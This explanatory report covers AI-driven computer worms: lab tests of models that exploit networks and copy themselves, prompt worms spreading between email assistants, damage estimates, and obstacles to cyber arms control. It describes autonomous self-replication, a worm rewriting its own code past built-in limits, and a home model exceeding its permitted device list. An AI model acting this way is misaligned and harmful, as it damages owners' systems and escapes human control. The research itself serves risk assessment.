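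Attempts to stop worms after release have had mixed results. WannaCry's kill switch worked because an outsider found it within hours and the worm's authors had not protected it. EternalRocks, another worm of 2017, used seven of the leaked NSA tools but had no destructive payload. Its author shut it down within a few weeks, after journalists wrote about it. Stuxnet's authors had far greater resources but could not shut their worm down, because much of its code was running on controllers with no internet connection.

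## Worms driven by AI models

Every copy of WannaCry relied on the same exploit, so one patch protected a computer from all of them. An AI-driven worm has no fixed set of exploits, and its AI model can change the plan when an attack fails. Researchers at the University of Toronto, Palisade Research and Anthropic tested programs of this kind in 2026, all in laboratories and against machines that were easy to attack.

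### What changes when a worm devises its own attacks

Suppose an office computer has an outdated file-sharing program, a reused password, and a control page open to the whole network. A conventional worm can enter only if its author prepared for at least one of these weaknesses. An AI-driven worm can look for all three, so the owner has to fix all three, and no patch exists for a reused password. Patching still helps because each fix removes one of the worm's options, but it no longer gives the near-certain protection it gave against WannaCry.

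Attackers used to choose between paying skilled people to tailor an attack to one valuable target and spending almost nothing to release a worm that attacked every machine the same way. Guan and colleagues, the Toronto group, argue that an AI-driven worm removes this choice because the model tailors the attacks.

Running a capable model takes a lot of computing power, usually from a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at once. The worm can use its victims' machines for this. When it infects a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines, such as cameras, send their prompts to that model. The attacker pays nothing for further infections and doesn't need an account that an AI company could close.

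In exchange, the worm is slow. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of requests to its model for each machine it attacked.

### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues tested their worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices. They planted at least one vulnerability on each machine. Some were well-known software flaws, including the one WannaCry exploited, and others were careless practices such as default passwords. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one copy of the worm and left it alone for seven days.

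On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70 per cent) and copied itself to 20.4 (61.8 per cent). The chain of copies averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in two of the runs. Guan and colleagues also give 61.8 per cent for copying, but they write that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network because they divide the 23.1 machines by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified instead of by all 33 machines.

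The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single GPU. Earlier evaluations had found such models too weak for this work. Guan and colleagues attribute their different result to the harness, the ordinary software around the model, which supplied facts the model lacked and handled routine steps. For example, the researchers wrote the tools that copied the worm to a new machine, because the model made too many mistakes when it tried to do this alone. With those tools, the worm installed itself on 88 per cent of the machines it had exploited. Testing a model without a good harness can therefore greatly underestimate what an attacker could do with that model.

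The worm identified the planted vulnerability in 82 per cent of attempts, but only 44 per cent of its attempts at exploitation succeeded. In about two-thirds of the failures, it chose a suitable technique but wrote faulty code. It did better against Linux services than against web applications and Windows. After a failure, other copies could try the same machine with a different plan, which is how the worm eventually took over most of the network. Coding errors should become rarer as models get better at programming, so the 70 per cent result, which comes from one small model, is probably not an upper limit.

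Three machines had vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm looked them up in a library of published vulnerabilities and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Its success ranged from 15 of 17 attempts for a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag to 13 of 27 for a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool. For the two Linux flaws, one document with public exploit instructions was enough. The test therefore shows that the worm could follow new instructions, which is easier than working out an exploit from the announcement of a flaw alone.

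Owners may have much less time to patch than the 59 days they had before WannaCry, when somebody first had to build a worm around the leaked exploit. Guan and colleagues think their worm could start exploiting a new vulnerability within hours of its publication. In practice, the delay would depend on how soon somebody published usable instructions and whether the worm could find them.

### How far the worm lived on stolen computing power

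During the 15 runs, every copy of the worm sent its requests to a shared pool of GPUs in the laboratory instead of running the model on compromised machines, because the researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several test networks at once. In a separate test, the worm tried to set up its model and a new copy of itself on machines with their own GPUs. It succeeded in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts.

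Each part of the process therefore works, but the experiments do not show a week-long outbreak that ran entirely on GPUs the worm had captured. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting with one captured GPU might spread more slowly than theirs did, because its copies would have to queue for that chip. They chose a model that fits on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which is common in data centres but not in offices or homes. Copies on ordinary machines would need a connection to a captured GPU elsewhere, and could not plan if the network blocked such connections.

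The worm took about five days to reach half of the network. It spread roughly linearly at first, not exponentially as the simple epidemic model predicts, so doubling the number of copies did not double the speed. This may be partly because the pool of GPUs was fixed, and partly because the network was small and the easy targets soon ran out. Whatever the cause, a doubling time calculated from these runs would not reliably predict how fast a larger outbreak would grow.

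The worm rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts, so the researchers checked the machines directly as well as reading its logs. They placed every barrier meant to contain the worm outside the machines it could take over. This behaviour is a problem for anyone hoping to build limits into a worm, as Stuxnet's developers did. Such limits work only while the code stays as written, and an AI-driven worm might remove them while trying to get round some other obstacle.

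### What the test network lacked

The network had no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewall, and every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues disclose these conditions and call the flat layout a worst case. In their FAQ, they say that even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach, but none of the 15 runs used a segmented network.

The proportion of machines that are vulnerable matters more for this worm than for its predecessors. Slammer lost about a quarter of a millisecond on each miss, but a worm that reasons about each target could waste hours on a machine with no usable flaw. Every machine this worm tried on the Toronto network was vulnerable. If only one in ten were, it would use most of its captured computing power on failed attacks, unless it learned to recognise hopeless targets early.

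The researchers also gave the worm no means of hiding. It contacted its other copies over unusual channels, added its own login keys to machines and reused stolen passwords in a regular pattern, all of which monitoring software can detect. The researchers attribute these traces to their design and expect that an attacker could use the same model to find ways to avoid detection. That is plausible, but they deliberately did not build such a version, so how well it would work against alert defenders is unknown.

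Outsiders cannot yet repeat the experiment because Guan and colleagues withheld the name of the model, the design of the harness and other details that would help someone build the worm. They informed several Canadian government bodies before publication and are working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to apply for access.

### Palisade's replication tests

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* in May 2026. In the tests, an AI agent had to find and exploit a vulnerability in a web application on another machine, obtain login details there, and set up a working AI model with a copy of its own harness and instructions. The tests covered four kinds of vulnerability.

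| Model directing the attack | Model it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | Its own weights | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Its own weights | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | Qwen weights | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | Qwen weights | 33% |

Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single GPU, did better than an older model in its family, which had more than four times as many parameters. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to which open-weight models could drive a worm.

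In the 81 per cent of attempts that succeeded, Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, did not copy itself, because its weights are on Anthropic's servers. It installed a Qwen model, and any further spread from that machine would depend on Qwen's much lower success rate. Palisade found that the process can continue from machine to machine, with each new copy attacking another. At a success rate of 33 per cent, however, an outbreak would keep growing only if each copy made more than three attempts before somebody removed it. At 6 per cent, each copy would need about 17 attempts.

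The conditions favoured the attacker here as well. Live in the Future, a commentary site, points out that each target had a GPU able to run the model and ran a vulnerable application that a competent administrator would have patched. The agents had explicit instructions to replicate, and the harness approved their commands automatically.

A year earlier, in 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that covers obtaining resources, stealing model weights, copying a model to new hardware and keeping it running there. They tested five of the most capable models of the time and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the parts and were improving rapidly. Palisade's agents later completed a whole sequence from break-in to working copy, but the tests differ too much to compare scores directly.

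### Anthropic's tests on household devices

The Toronto and Palisade worms needed powerful GPUs, which few households own. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic examined whether a worm could manage with cheap devices. They published three main results, each from a different experiment.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that researchers bought 15 Android television boxes, connected them and ran one model across all of them. The model was a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole model, so each held a piece of it. Because the researchers set this up themselves, the experiment shows only that such hardware can run the model.

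It ran at only 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short word or part of a word, so a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes. If a worm needed 300 such answers to get into one machine, a group of 15 boxes would take three and a half days to produce them.

In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman had models install the software needed to run an AI model on various types of hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types. Conventional malware works only on the devices its author prepared it for, and household devices vary widely. A worm that could adapt to unfamiliar devices could infect far more of them.

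The test of whether the worm could spread used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. A model had to find the other machines, copy the worm to them and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

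Two simplifications greatly weaken this result. The machines accepted commands through an open connection without a login, so the worm did not have to break in. Zhou and Freeman therefore call their success rate an upper bound. The model directing the attack also ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small for it, and switching off that server would have stopped the worm. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

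Small models also got better at the set-up task when they left notes for later copies. Their success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. A worm might therefore become more effective during an outbreak without anyone retraining its model.

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of a worm on household devices to double every few days. That would leave people time to respond, but few people inspect a television box or an oven for malware. The worm would also have no central server to shut down, so internet providers, device makers and owners would have to stop it.

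They forecast that a small model will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, and that small self-copying programs may be possible soon after. They call this a rough estimate, and it assumes that small models keep improving at their historical rate. The test machines required no login, so even if the forecast is right, a worm would still have to break into real devices, although many cheap ones are badly secured.

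### Worms made of prompts

Some researchers use the term "AI worm" differently, for text that spreads between AI assistants. In 2025 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described a well-known example, Morris II, named after the worm of 1988. It is an email containing instructions to an AI model. An assistant that handles its owner's email stores the message and later consults it while drafting a reply. The instructions cause the assistant to copy the text into its reply, and the recipient's assistant then does the same. AgentWorm, first published as ClawWorm, also spreads as a prompt from one AI agent to another.

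A prompt worm works because a language model cannot reliably distinguish the text it should process from the instructions it should follow. The worm can do harm without taking over the computer, by using what the assistant is already allowed to do, such as reading and sending email. Guan and colleagues distinguish prompt worms from their own worm by the role of the AI model. A prompt worm targets the model and spreads through it, whereas in their worm the model plans the attack.

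A prompt worm can spread only through assistants that will pass it on, and the companies that run them can filter messages, restrict what an assistant may send without approval, or switch a feature off for everyone at once. These measures would not affect a worm that runs an open-weight model on captured machines. A single attack could combine the two methods, but the experiments in Toronto and at Palisade and Anthropic did not.

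### The dispute over real-world feasibility

Anthropic's study drew criticism within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' testing software launched the AI programs, the programs were instructed to spread, and the target machines needed no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar points, while the business professor Ethan Mollick took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

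Some of Kurtzer's points are stronger than others. The instructions to spread matter little for malware, because a criminal would give the same ones. They would matter if the question were whether a model might start copying itself unprompted. The absence of a login is a serious weakness in Anthropic's test, but the objection does not apply to Toronto's, where the worm had to break in to every machine, sometimes with passwords it had found on others. The individual vulnerabilities in the Toronto experiment were realistic, since the researchers took them from catalogues of flaws and techniques that attackers use, but it was unrealistic that every machine was vulnerable and undefended.

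Another difficulty is the size of the model. The Slammer worm was 404 bytes long. A model with 26 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter, takes up 13 gigabytes, about 30 million times as much. Copying it would take under two minutes on a fast office network, but about an hour and a half over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second. Monitoring tools on many networks would flag such a transfer as unusual.

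A worm can spread without sending a model's weights to every machine it infects. In the Toronto design, most copies do not carry a model. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could also download the weights again from the public libraries where developers share them. The infected machine would then not have to send them, but the libraries' operators might notice or block the downloads.

Smaller models are easier to move but less capable. Saxton, who writes about AI security, put a model with one billion parameters on the cheap single-board computer that runs the lights in his house. The file was 768 megabytes, and the model wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than he could read. It passed six of his eight checks. When he asked it to turn on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it produced the command anyway. A version four times as large would not fit alongside the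 software the computer normally runs.

Saxton concludes that computing power is no longer the hard part. His figures, which come from one evening with one device, also support a more cautious reading. A model that fits on a single cheap device is fast but makes elementary mistakes, and the 26-billion-parameter model that Anthropic spread over 15 boxes was more than 30 times slower. Until small models improve, a worm on household devices would be either error-prone or slow.

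It is also unclear how easily defenders would notice such a worm. The Toronto worm did nothing to hide itself, and a more careful one could avoid leaving the most obvious traces. It would still have to probe machines, either move large files or send a steady stream of requests to a captured GPU, and keep that GPU busy for days. A company that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing this activity, but a household probably does not. The experts covered in Page (2026), *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, also differed on how much alarm the Toronto result justified.

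### Whether an AI-driven worm has appeared outside a laboratory

No public report seems to describe an AI-driven worm spreading outside a laboratory. Guan and colleagues say their worm has never left its isolated network. Attackers use AI models at run time, but in each known case the malware or campaign lacked at least one feature of an AI-driven worm.

The closest example is CLOSEDQUORUM, malware that queries four AI models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini) before choosing its next action. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that the malware can keep operating if it loses access to one of them. The article gives no indication that it copies itself to other machines. It also relies on outside services, so their operators could in principle cut it off, but all of them would have to act.

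In 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against real organisations in which attackers used its Claude model to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including finding vulnerabilities and stealing passwords. The campaign was not a worm, because it did not spread by itself and people directed it, making four to six important decisions in each operation.

The lack of reports of AI-driven worms is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for conventional worms. Researchers recognised Code Red because hundreds of thousands of machines were sending out the same attack. An AI-driven worm could enter one company through a stolen password and the next through a web application, and investigators at each might mistake it for a human intruder. They would be more likely to identify it if they found the model or the harness on an infected machine and compared their findings with those from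 other victims.

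## How much damage AI-assisted worms could do

An AI-assisted worm is a conventional worm built with the help of an AI model. After release it runs on fixed code, as WannaCry and NotPetya did, so it doesn't need captured GPUs and can spread within hours. Halstead and Righetti estimated how much damage such worms would do if AI made the hardest part of building them much easier. They considered only worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, and counted only economic costs. They concluded that such AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage (the chance of an attack multiplied by its cost) from the first major attack.

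### What makes an exploit "elite"

The hardest part, in their view, is developing what they call an elite exploit, which includes finding the vulnerability it uses. An elite exploit meets four conditions:

- It works without the victim clicking on or opening anything.
- It lets an attacker run any code on the machine from a distance.
- It gives the attacker at least an administrator's control.
- It works on more than 10 million systems.

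A worm that spreads without users clicking anything can reach them before anyone warns them, and one with administrator control of a machine can destroy backups as well as files. EternalBlue, the NSA exploit used in WannaCry and NotPetya, met all four conditions. Code Red's exploit met all but the fourth, because it worked on only a few hundred thousand servers.

The most powerful exploits have become harder to write. EternalBlue gave full control of a machine in one step, but modern systems isolate programs from one another, so an attacker would now probably have to chain three or four exploits to get the same result.

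### Evidence that exploits are the bottleneck

Many people were willing to release worms when it was easy. A dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer lists 17 major worms, 13 of them from 1999 to 2004. Lone hackers launched at least three of those 13 and probably five more. One of them, ILOVEYOU, took one person an estimated two weeks of work and infected about 50 million computers. Its author apparently wanted to prove his skill.

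Microsoft then introduced email filtering and regular patches, and a change to Windows XP's default settings in 2004 raised the share of users with up-to-date software from 5 to 90 per cent. The dataset contains no major worm launched by a lone hacker since then.

This history is better evidence that people were willing to release worms than that a lack of exploits held them back. Most of the early worms spread by email and needed the recipient to click, and only two of the 13, Nimda and Sasser, used exploits that Halstead and Righetti would call elite. Better defences blocked the easy ways to spread, and using an elite exploit is one of the harder ways still available.

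The leak of the NSA's tools in 2017 is more direct evidence. WannaCry and NotPetya, the only major worms in the dataset after 2008, appeared within weeks of the leak. Halstead and Righetti estimate that EternalBlue cost the NSA between $182,000 and $910,000 to develop, depending on whether one person or five did the work. Criminals now sell payloads like those of the two worms for about $1,000.

Market prices also suggest that elite exploits are scarce. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for each, and prices would collapse if thousands of lone hackers could produce them. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to sort through 287 previously unknown vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited since 2020. In this preliminary analysis, they found nine elite exploits, five of them from 2025, and could not trace any to a lone hacker.

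The 2017 leak also shows that building a destructive worm takes more than an exploit. Anyone could download EternalBlue for free, but no lone hacker is known to have built a destructive worm with it before most owners had patched their systems. Even North Korea's state hackers made numerous errors in WannaCry, which may have taken them 3 to 25 person-months. Halstead and Righetti think an AI model able to write elite exploits would probably also be good at the rest of the work of building a worm, since both depend on general programming ability.

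Attackers also don't always need an elite exploit. They could combine several weaker exploits, persuade users to click, or release a worm that changes its own methods. The worm that Guan and colleagues built took over most of its test network through ordinary weaknesses. The GovAI estimate leaves out all these routes.

### The risk model

Halstead and Righetti divide potential attackers into five classes, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. For each class they estimate two probabilities:

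- **Capability** is the chance that a randomly chosen member could, within a year, both develop an elite exploit and do the rest of the work on a worm.
- **Willingness** is the chance that at least one member would launch such a worm in a given year if able to.

Multiplying the two gives p, the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of at least one attack from any class is 1 minus the product of all five values of (1 − p). Multiplying this chance by the damage per attack gives the expected damage.

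The table shows their median estimates without further progress in AI. The numbers of attackers come from their survey.

| Class of attacker | Number | Willingness | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | About 1 million | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 100–1,000 | 4% | 6% | 33% |
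| State with a team of 100, such as North Korea | 10–50 | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| State with a team of 1,000, such as China | About 5 | 3% | 95% | 100% |

For the most capable states, the annual probability of an attack, p, is 0.95 × 1.00 × 0.03, or 2.85 per cent. The expected damage from this class would be $285 million a year if an attack cost $10 billion, and about $4.3 billion a year if it cost $150 billion, which Halstead and Righetti treat as a rough upper bound. All five classes together give a 4.2 per cent chance of an attack each year, nearly all of it from states.

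AI would matter most for professional hackers working alone, who are numerous and often willing but lack the skill. Their p is now 0.001 × 0.08 × 0.85, or about one attack in 15,000 years. If AI raised their chance of developing an elite exploit from 0.1 per cent to 25 per cent and changed nothing else, p would rise to 1.7 per cent, adding about $170 million a year at $10 billion per attack. If AI also did the rest of the work, p would be 21 per cent and the added damage about $2.1 billion a year. In these simple illustrations, the damage depends heavily on whether AI helps with the whole worm or only the exploit. Halstead and Righetti instead ran simulations over the full range of each estimate.

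### The survey

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. In July and August 2025, 8 experts and 13 superforecasters took part. Only 4 experts and 13 superforecasters responded again in December 2025 and January 2026. Participants received about $700 on average and read a 16-page summary of the research without its probability estimates.

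They compared two worlds. In the first, there is no further progress in AI. In the second, a study finds that frontier AI enables 25 per cent of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. By default, the AI models in the second world are open-weight and have no safeguards.

| Median forecast for 2026 | Group | Without AI progress | With the new capability |
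|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The roughly threefold rise in the chance of a $10 billion attack is more credible than the damage totals for all worms. Halstead and Righetti call the totals that assume no AI progress implausible, since worms have cost only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. Unlikely catastrophes may explain much of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 per cent chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected total.

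### How well the estimate holds up

With so few respondents, one or two people could shift a median. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the report.

Respondents disagreed most about whether attackers would be willing to launch a destructive worm. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that at least one team of ten experienced hackers would launch one if able to. The median superforecaster gave 90 per cent, and Halstead and Righetti gave 4 per cent. For the most capable states, the median expert gave 35 per cent, the median superforecaster 5 per cent, and Halstead and Righetti 3 per cent.

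Their low figures are based on how such groups have behaved. The criminals behind the Conficker worm of 2008 infected about 10 million machines but never used them for a major attack, because the worm had drawn too much attention. North Korea has earned far more from targeted thefts than from WannaCry, and Russia's NotPetya also damaged Russian companies. But a terrorist group might not fear the consequences, and a state at war might accept them.

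Because of this disagreement, the formula gives very different yearly chances of an attack without further AI progress: about 4 per cent using the median answers from Halstead and Righetti, 26 per cent using the superforecasters' and 38 per cent using the experts'. The record of two major attacks since 2009 suggests about 13 per cent.

Halstead and Righetti note that the three sets of estimates mostly agree on the order of magnitude of the damage. This agreement is weaker evidence because the estimates are not fully independent. Halstead and Righetti adjusted some of their own capability estimates towards the survey's answers, and they used their own figures for damage per attack in all three versions of the model. Their report also gives two different lower bounds for damage per attack, $1 billion in one place and $10 billion in another.

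The model probably understates the danger from large classes of attackers. In the model, everyone in a class is equally capable, so a 25 per cent capability means a one-in-four chance that all professional hackers can develop elite exploits. In the survey's scenario, however, a quarter of professional hackers can, which would be at least 2,500 people. If ten professional hackers wanted to release a worm in a given year, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being able to build one, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one of them could. The figure in the model would be 2 per cent. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge in a footnote that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

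Two other assumptions raise the estimate. One is that defenders gain nothing from the same AI, although they could use it to find and patch vulnerabilities first. The other is that anyone can download the model and use it without restrictions. The median respondents in both groups thought that safeguards or early access for defenders would reduce the risk.

### Exploit writing and open-weight models in late 2026

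The survey took place when AI models were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. The median expert expected the capability in the scenario to arrive in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, according to the report's summary (the main text gives 2032 and 2030). Halstead and Righetti now say these forecasts look conservative.

They changed their view because of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit a set of vulnerabilities in Firefox. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and only with some of the browser's protections removed. Given the same vulnerabilities, Mythos produced 181 working exploits. In another test, Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first of them within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

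Mythos came close to an elite exploit. It wrote an exploit for the FreeBSD operating system that needed no click or password and gave full control of the machine, but too few computers run FreeBSD to meet the 10-million threshold. It also found eight ways to gain full control of Windows, though these work only for an attacker who already has some access to the machine. Specialists with very large computing budgets obtained these results, so the results do not show what a moderately skilled person could do with the model.

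Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations. It released Fable, a version with strong safeguards, to the public, then suspended it in June 2026 after a US export-control directive. Fable has since returned, and version 5.2 is the strongest publicly available model as of December 2026.

The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading closed models. If the same gap applies to exploit writing, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos was in April may arrive soon or already exist. Halstead and Righetti think it is hard to rule out that such a model, without safeguards, would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits. The Toronto worm does not show whether this is true, because its open-weight model attacked known weaknesses on undefended machines. A direct test would be to give moderately skilled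 hackers an open-weight model and three months to find and exploit new vulnerabilities in widely used software.

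## Why malware is harder to control than physical weapons

Arms control treaties usually limit objects that inspectors can find, count and destroy. Malware is information, which people can copy, hide and send abroad in seconds, so methods designed for missiles or nerve gas work poorly for it. However, once malware has been used, the target can often learn from it how to block it, which is not true of most physical weapons.

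| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Conventional | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Certain ingredients, many with industrial uses | A sample of the pathogen | Explosives, specialised parts | None |
| Visible production | Large plants | Plants that leave chemical traces | Laboratories that resemble medical ones | Factories | Usually none |
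| Countable stocks | Yes | Yes, by weight | Hardly, as a small sample regrows | Yes, for large weapons | No |
| Cost per copy | High | Moderate | Low | Low for rifles, high for missiles | Almost nothing |
| Use helps the target block the next attack | No | Slightly | Sometimes, after months | Rarely | Often, within days |
| Attribution | Usually fast | Often disputed | Slow | Usually fast | Often slow |
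| Who owns the means | A few states | States, chemical companies | States, laboratories, drug companies | States, companies, some individuals | Anyone with a computer |

### Materials, production and stocks

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large, expensive plants can produce. Making chemical weapons requires particular ingredients and leaves traces. In 1994, while the Aum Shinrikyo cult was producing the nerve agent sarin at its compound in Japan, neighbours complained of fumes and police found a by-product of sarin in the soil. The police did not act in time to prevent the cult's attack on the Tokyo underground the following March, but they had physical evidence to investigate.

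Writing a worm produces no fumes that could give the work away. It is also within reach of amateurs. Herbert Lin notes in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons* (2016) that high-school students have been finding ways into computer systems for many years. Malware grew out of tinkering and engineering more than scientific research, so governments can do little to slow it by withholding research grants. Lin sees far fewer choke points for controlling malware than for controlling nuclear or biological technology.

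Malware meant to damage machinery is a partial exception, because its makers may need a replica of the target to test it on. Lin cites a press report that Stuxnet's makers tested it at Israel's Dimona nuclear complex. WannaCry attacked ordinary Windows computers, so its makers didn't need a replica.

Stocks of malware are also impossible to count in any useful way. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Reinhold and Reuter explain that nothing similar would work for code, because data has no fixed location, is effortless to copy, and has no quantity, such as a weight or a range, that a treaty could cap. A state that agreed to keep only ten exploits could hide spare copies on discs in any country, and would gain nothing by having a thousand copies of the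 same one.

### The problem of verification

Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?* describes a review of the obstacles to cyber arms control by Helene Pleil and colleagues at universities in Berlin and Darmstadt, based on published research and interviews with experts. The experts saw no chance of verifying a ban on cyber weapons, because inspections would be too intrusive. Inspectors would have to search the computers of armies and intelligence agencies, which hold many other secrets.

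Inspecting an exploit could also make it useless, because the inspector would learn which vulnerability to patch, whereas a missile still works after it has been counted. A government that wanted its permitted exploits to keep working could not show them to a rival.

Pleil and her colleagues found other obstacles that arise before verification begins. States have no agreed definition of a cyber weapon, the same laptop or program can serve civilian and military purposes, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Many governments are also only now discovering how useful these tools are. The researchers therefore recommend banning certain actions instead of the tools. This avoids the need to define and count programs, but enforcement then depends on identifying who carried out a banned action.

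Reinhold and Reuter suggest that AI could make inspection less intrusive. The parties would train a model to recognise weapons and protect it with a digital seal, a number calculated from the model that would change if anyone altered the model. The model would examine code without revealing it to the inspectors and output only whether it was a weapon. Reinhold and Reuter offer only an outline, and it leaves two large gaps. A government could withhold its most valuable programs from the model. And when a company's security testers and a criminal gang use the same program, examining the code cannot establish whether it is a weapon.

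### Copying and using malware

A Tomahawk cruise missile costs roughly $2 million, and the hundredth costs nearly as much as the first. Almost all the cost of malware goes into the first copy. EternalBlue was expensive to develop, but anyone could get it for free after it leaked. Controls on physical weapons can tolerate some leakage because a smuggler who steals ten rifles has only ten, whereas a single stolen exploit can be copied for every attacker who wants it.

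On the other hand, malware becomes less effective once it has been used, whereas surviving one missile strike leaves a city no better protected against the next. Lin notes that attackers can often use a cyber weapon only once, because breaking in usually reveals the vulnerability and the victim can then repair it. Victims of a worm can also share what they learn, and one patch can protect machines all over the world.

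Patches limit malware only on the machines where people install them, as WannaCry showed. Using malware also gives the target a working copy, which the target or anyone else who finds it can study and reuse.

### Attribution

Satellites can detect a ballistic missile launch and show where it came from. An attacker on a computer network can work through machines that belong to other people, as Morris did when he launched his worm from MIT. Worms make the attacker even harder to trace, because the computer that attacks a victim usually belongs to an earlier victim. Investigators have to trace the infections back to the first one, and the worm's author may have left no record of the route.

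Lin argues that people often overstate the difficulty of attributing cyber attacks. Attribution is hardest when nobody has seen the weapon before, the attackers have made no mistakes that expose them, and a government needs an answer quickly. Under other conditions it is often much easier. The United States publicly blamed North Korea within a month of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. But a worm that spreads in minutes may force a government to decide how to respond long before its investigators have finished.

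Even a victim that knows who broke in may not know why. Lin explains that only the payload determines whether an intruder is spying or preparing to destroy something, and the payload may not have run or even arrived when the victim discovers the break-in. A ban on destructive attacks but not espionage would therefore be very hard to enforce before the damage occurred.

AI could help both investigators and attackers. Established hacking groups reuse code and habits, and Reinhold and Reuter expect AI to recognise these similarities even after the groups modify their tools. They also warn that attackers who learned how such a system was trained could plant evidence to mislead it. AI-driven worms vary their attacks, so they would also leave investigators less repeated code to compare.

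### Who owns the means

Governments own nearly all the world's missiles, but they don't own the computers people use to write malware or employ most of the people who can write it. Private companies sell hacking as a service. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) traced connections between 435 entities in 42 countries in the spyware market alone.

Many owners of cyber weapons have good reasons to keep them. Lin considers testing one's own defences perhaps their most important beneficial use, and defenders can't do this properly without attackers' techniques. The same tools can also be used in real attacks. Artex, for example, is a framework in which AI agents test networks for weaknesses. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex : les cyberattaquants intensifient l'utilisation d'agents IA offensifs* (2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, several state-linked groups and criminals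 use it to map networks, attack passwords and search for vulnerabilities. In some intrusions they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. Attackers also reportedly used Artex against the European Commission. Banning Artex would take it away from legitimate testers, while many attackers would probably keep their copies.

### The likeness to biological weapons

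Biological agents are the physical weapons most like malware because they also replicate. A tiny sample can grow into a large stock, so limits on quantity do little to control them, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. It is also difficult to identify the attacker. After someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people, the FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect publicly. Biological weapons can also harm the attacker's own side, which Lin gives as one reason armies long saw limited value in them. NotPetya likewise damaged companies in Russia.

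Malware is harder to contain before release than a pathogen is. Someone who wants a dangerous pathogen needs a sample or the skill to construct one, and much laboratory skill comes only from practice. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the smallpox virus. A published exploit could not be confined in a similar way. Once released, malware can also spread around the world within minutes, as Slammer did, whereas a disease travels no faster than the people or animals that carry it.

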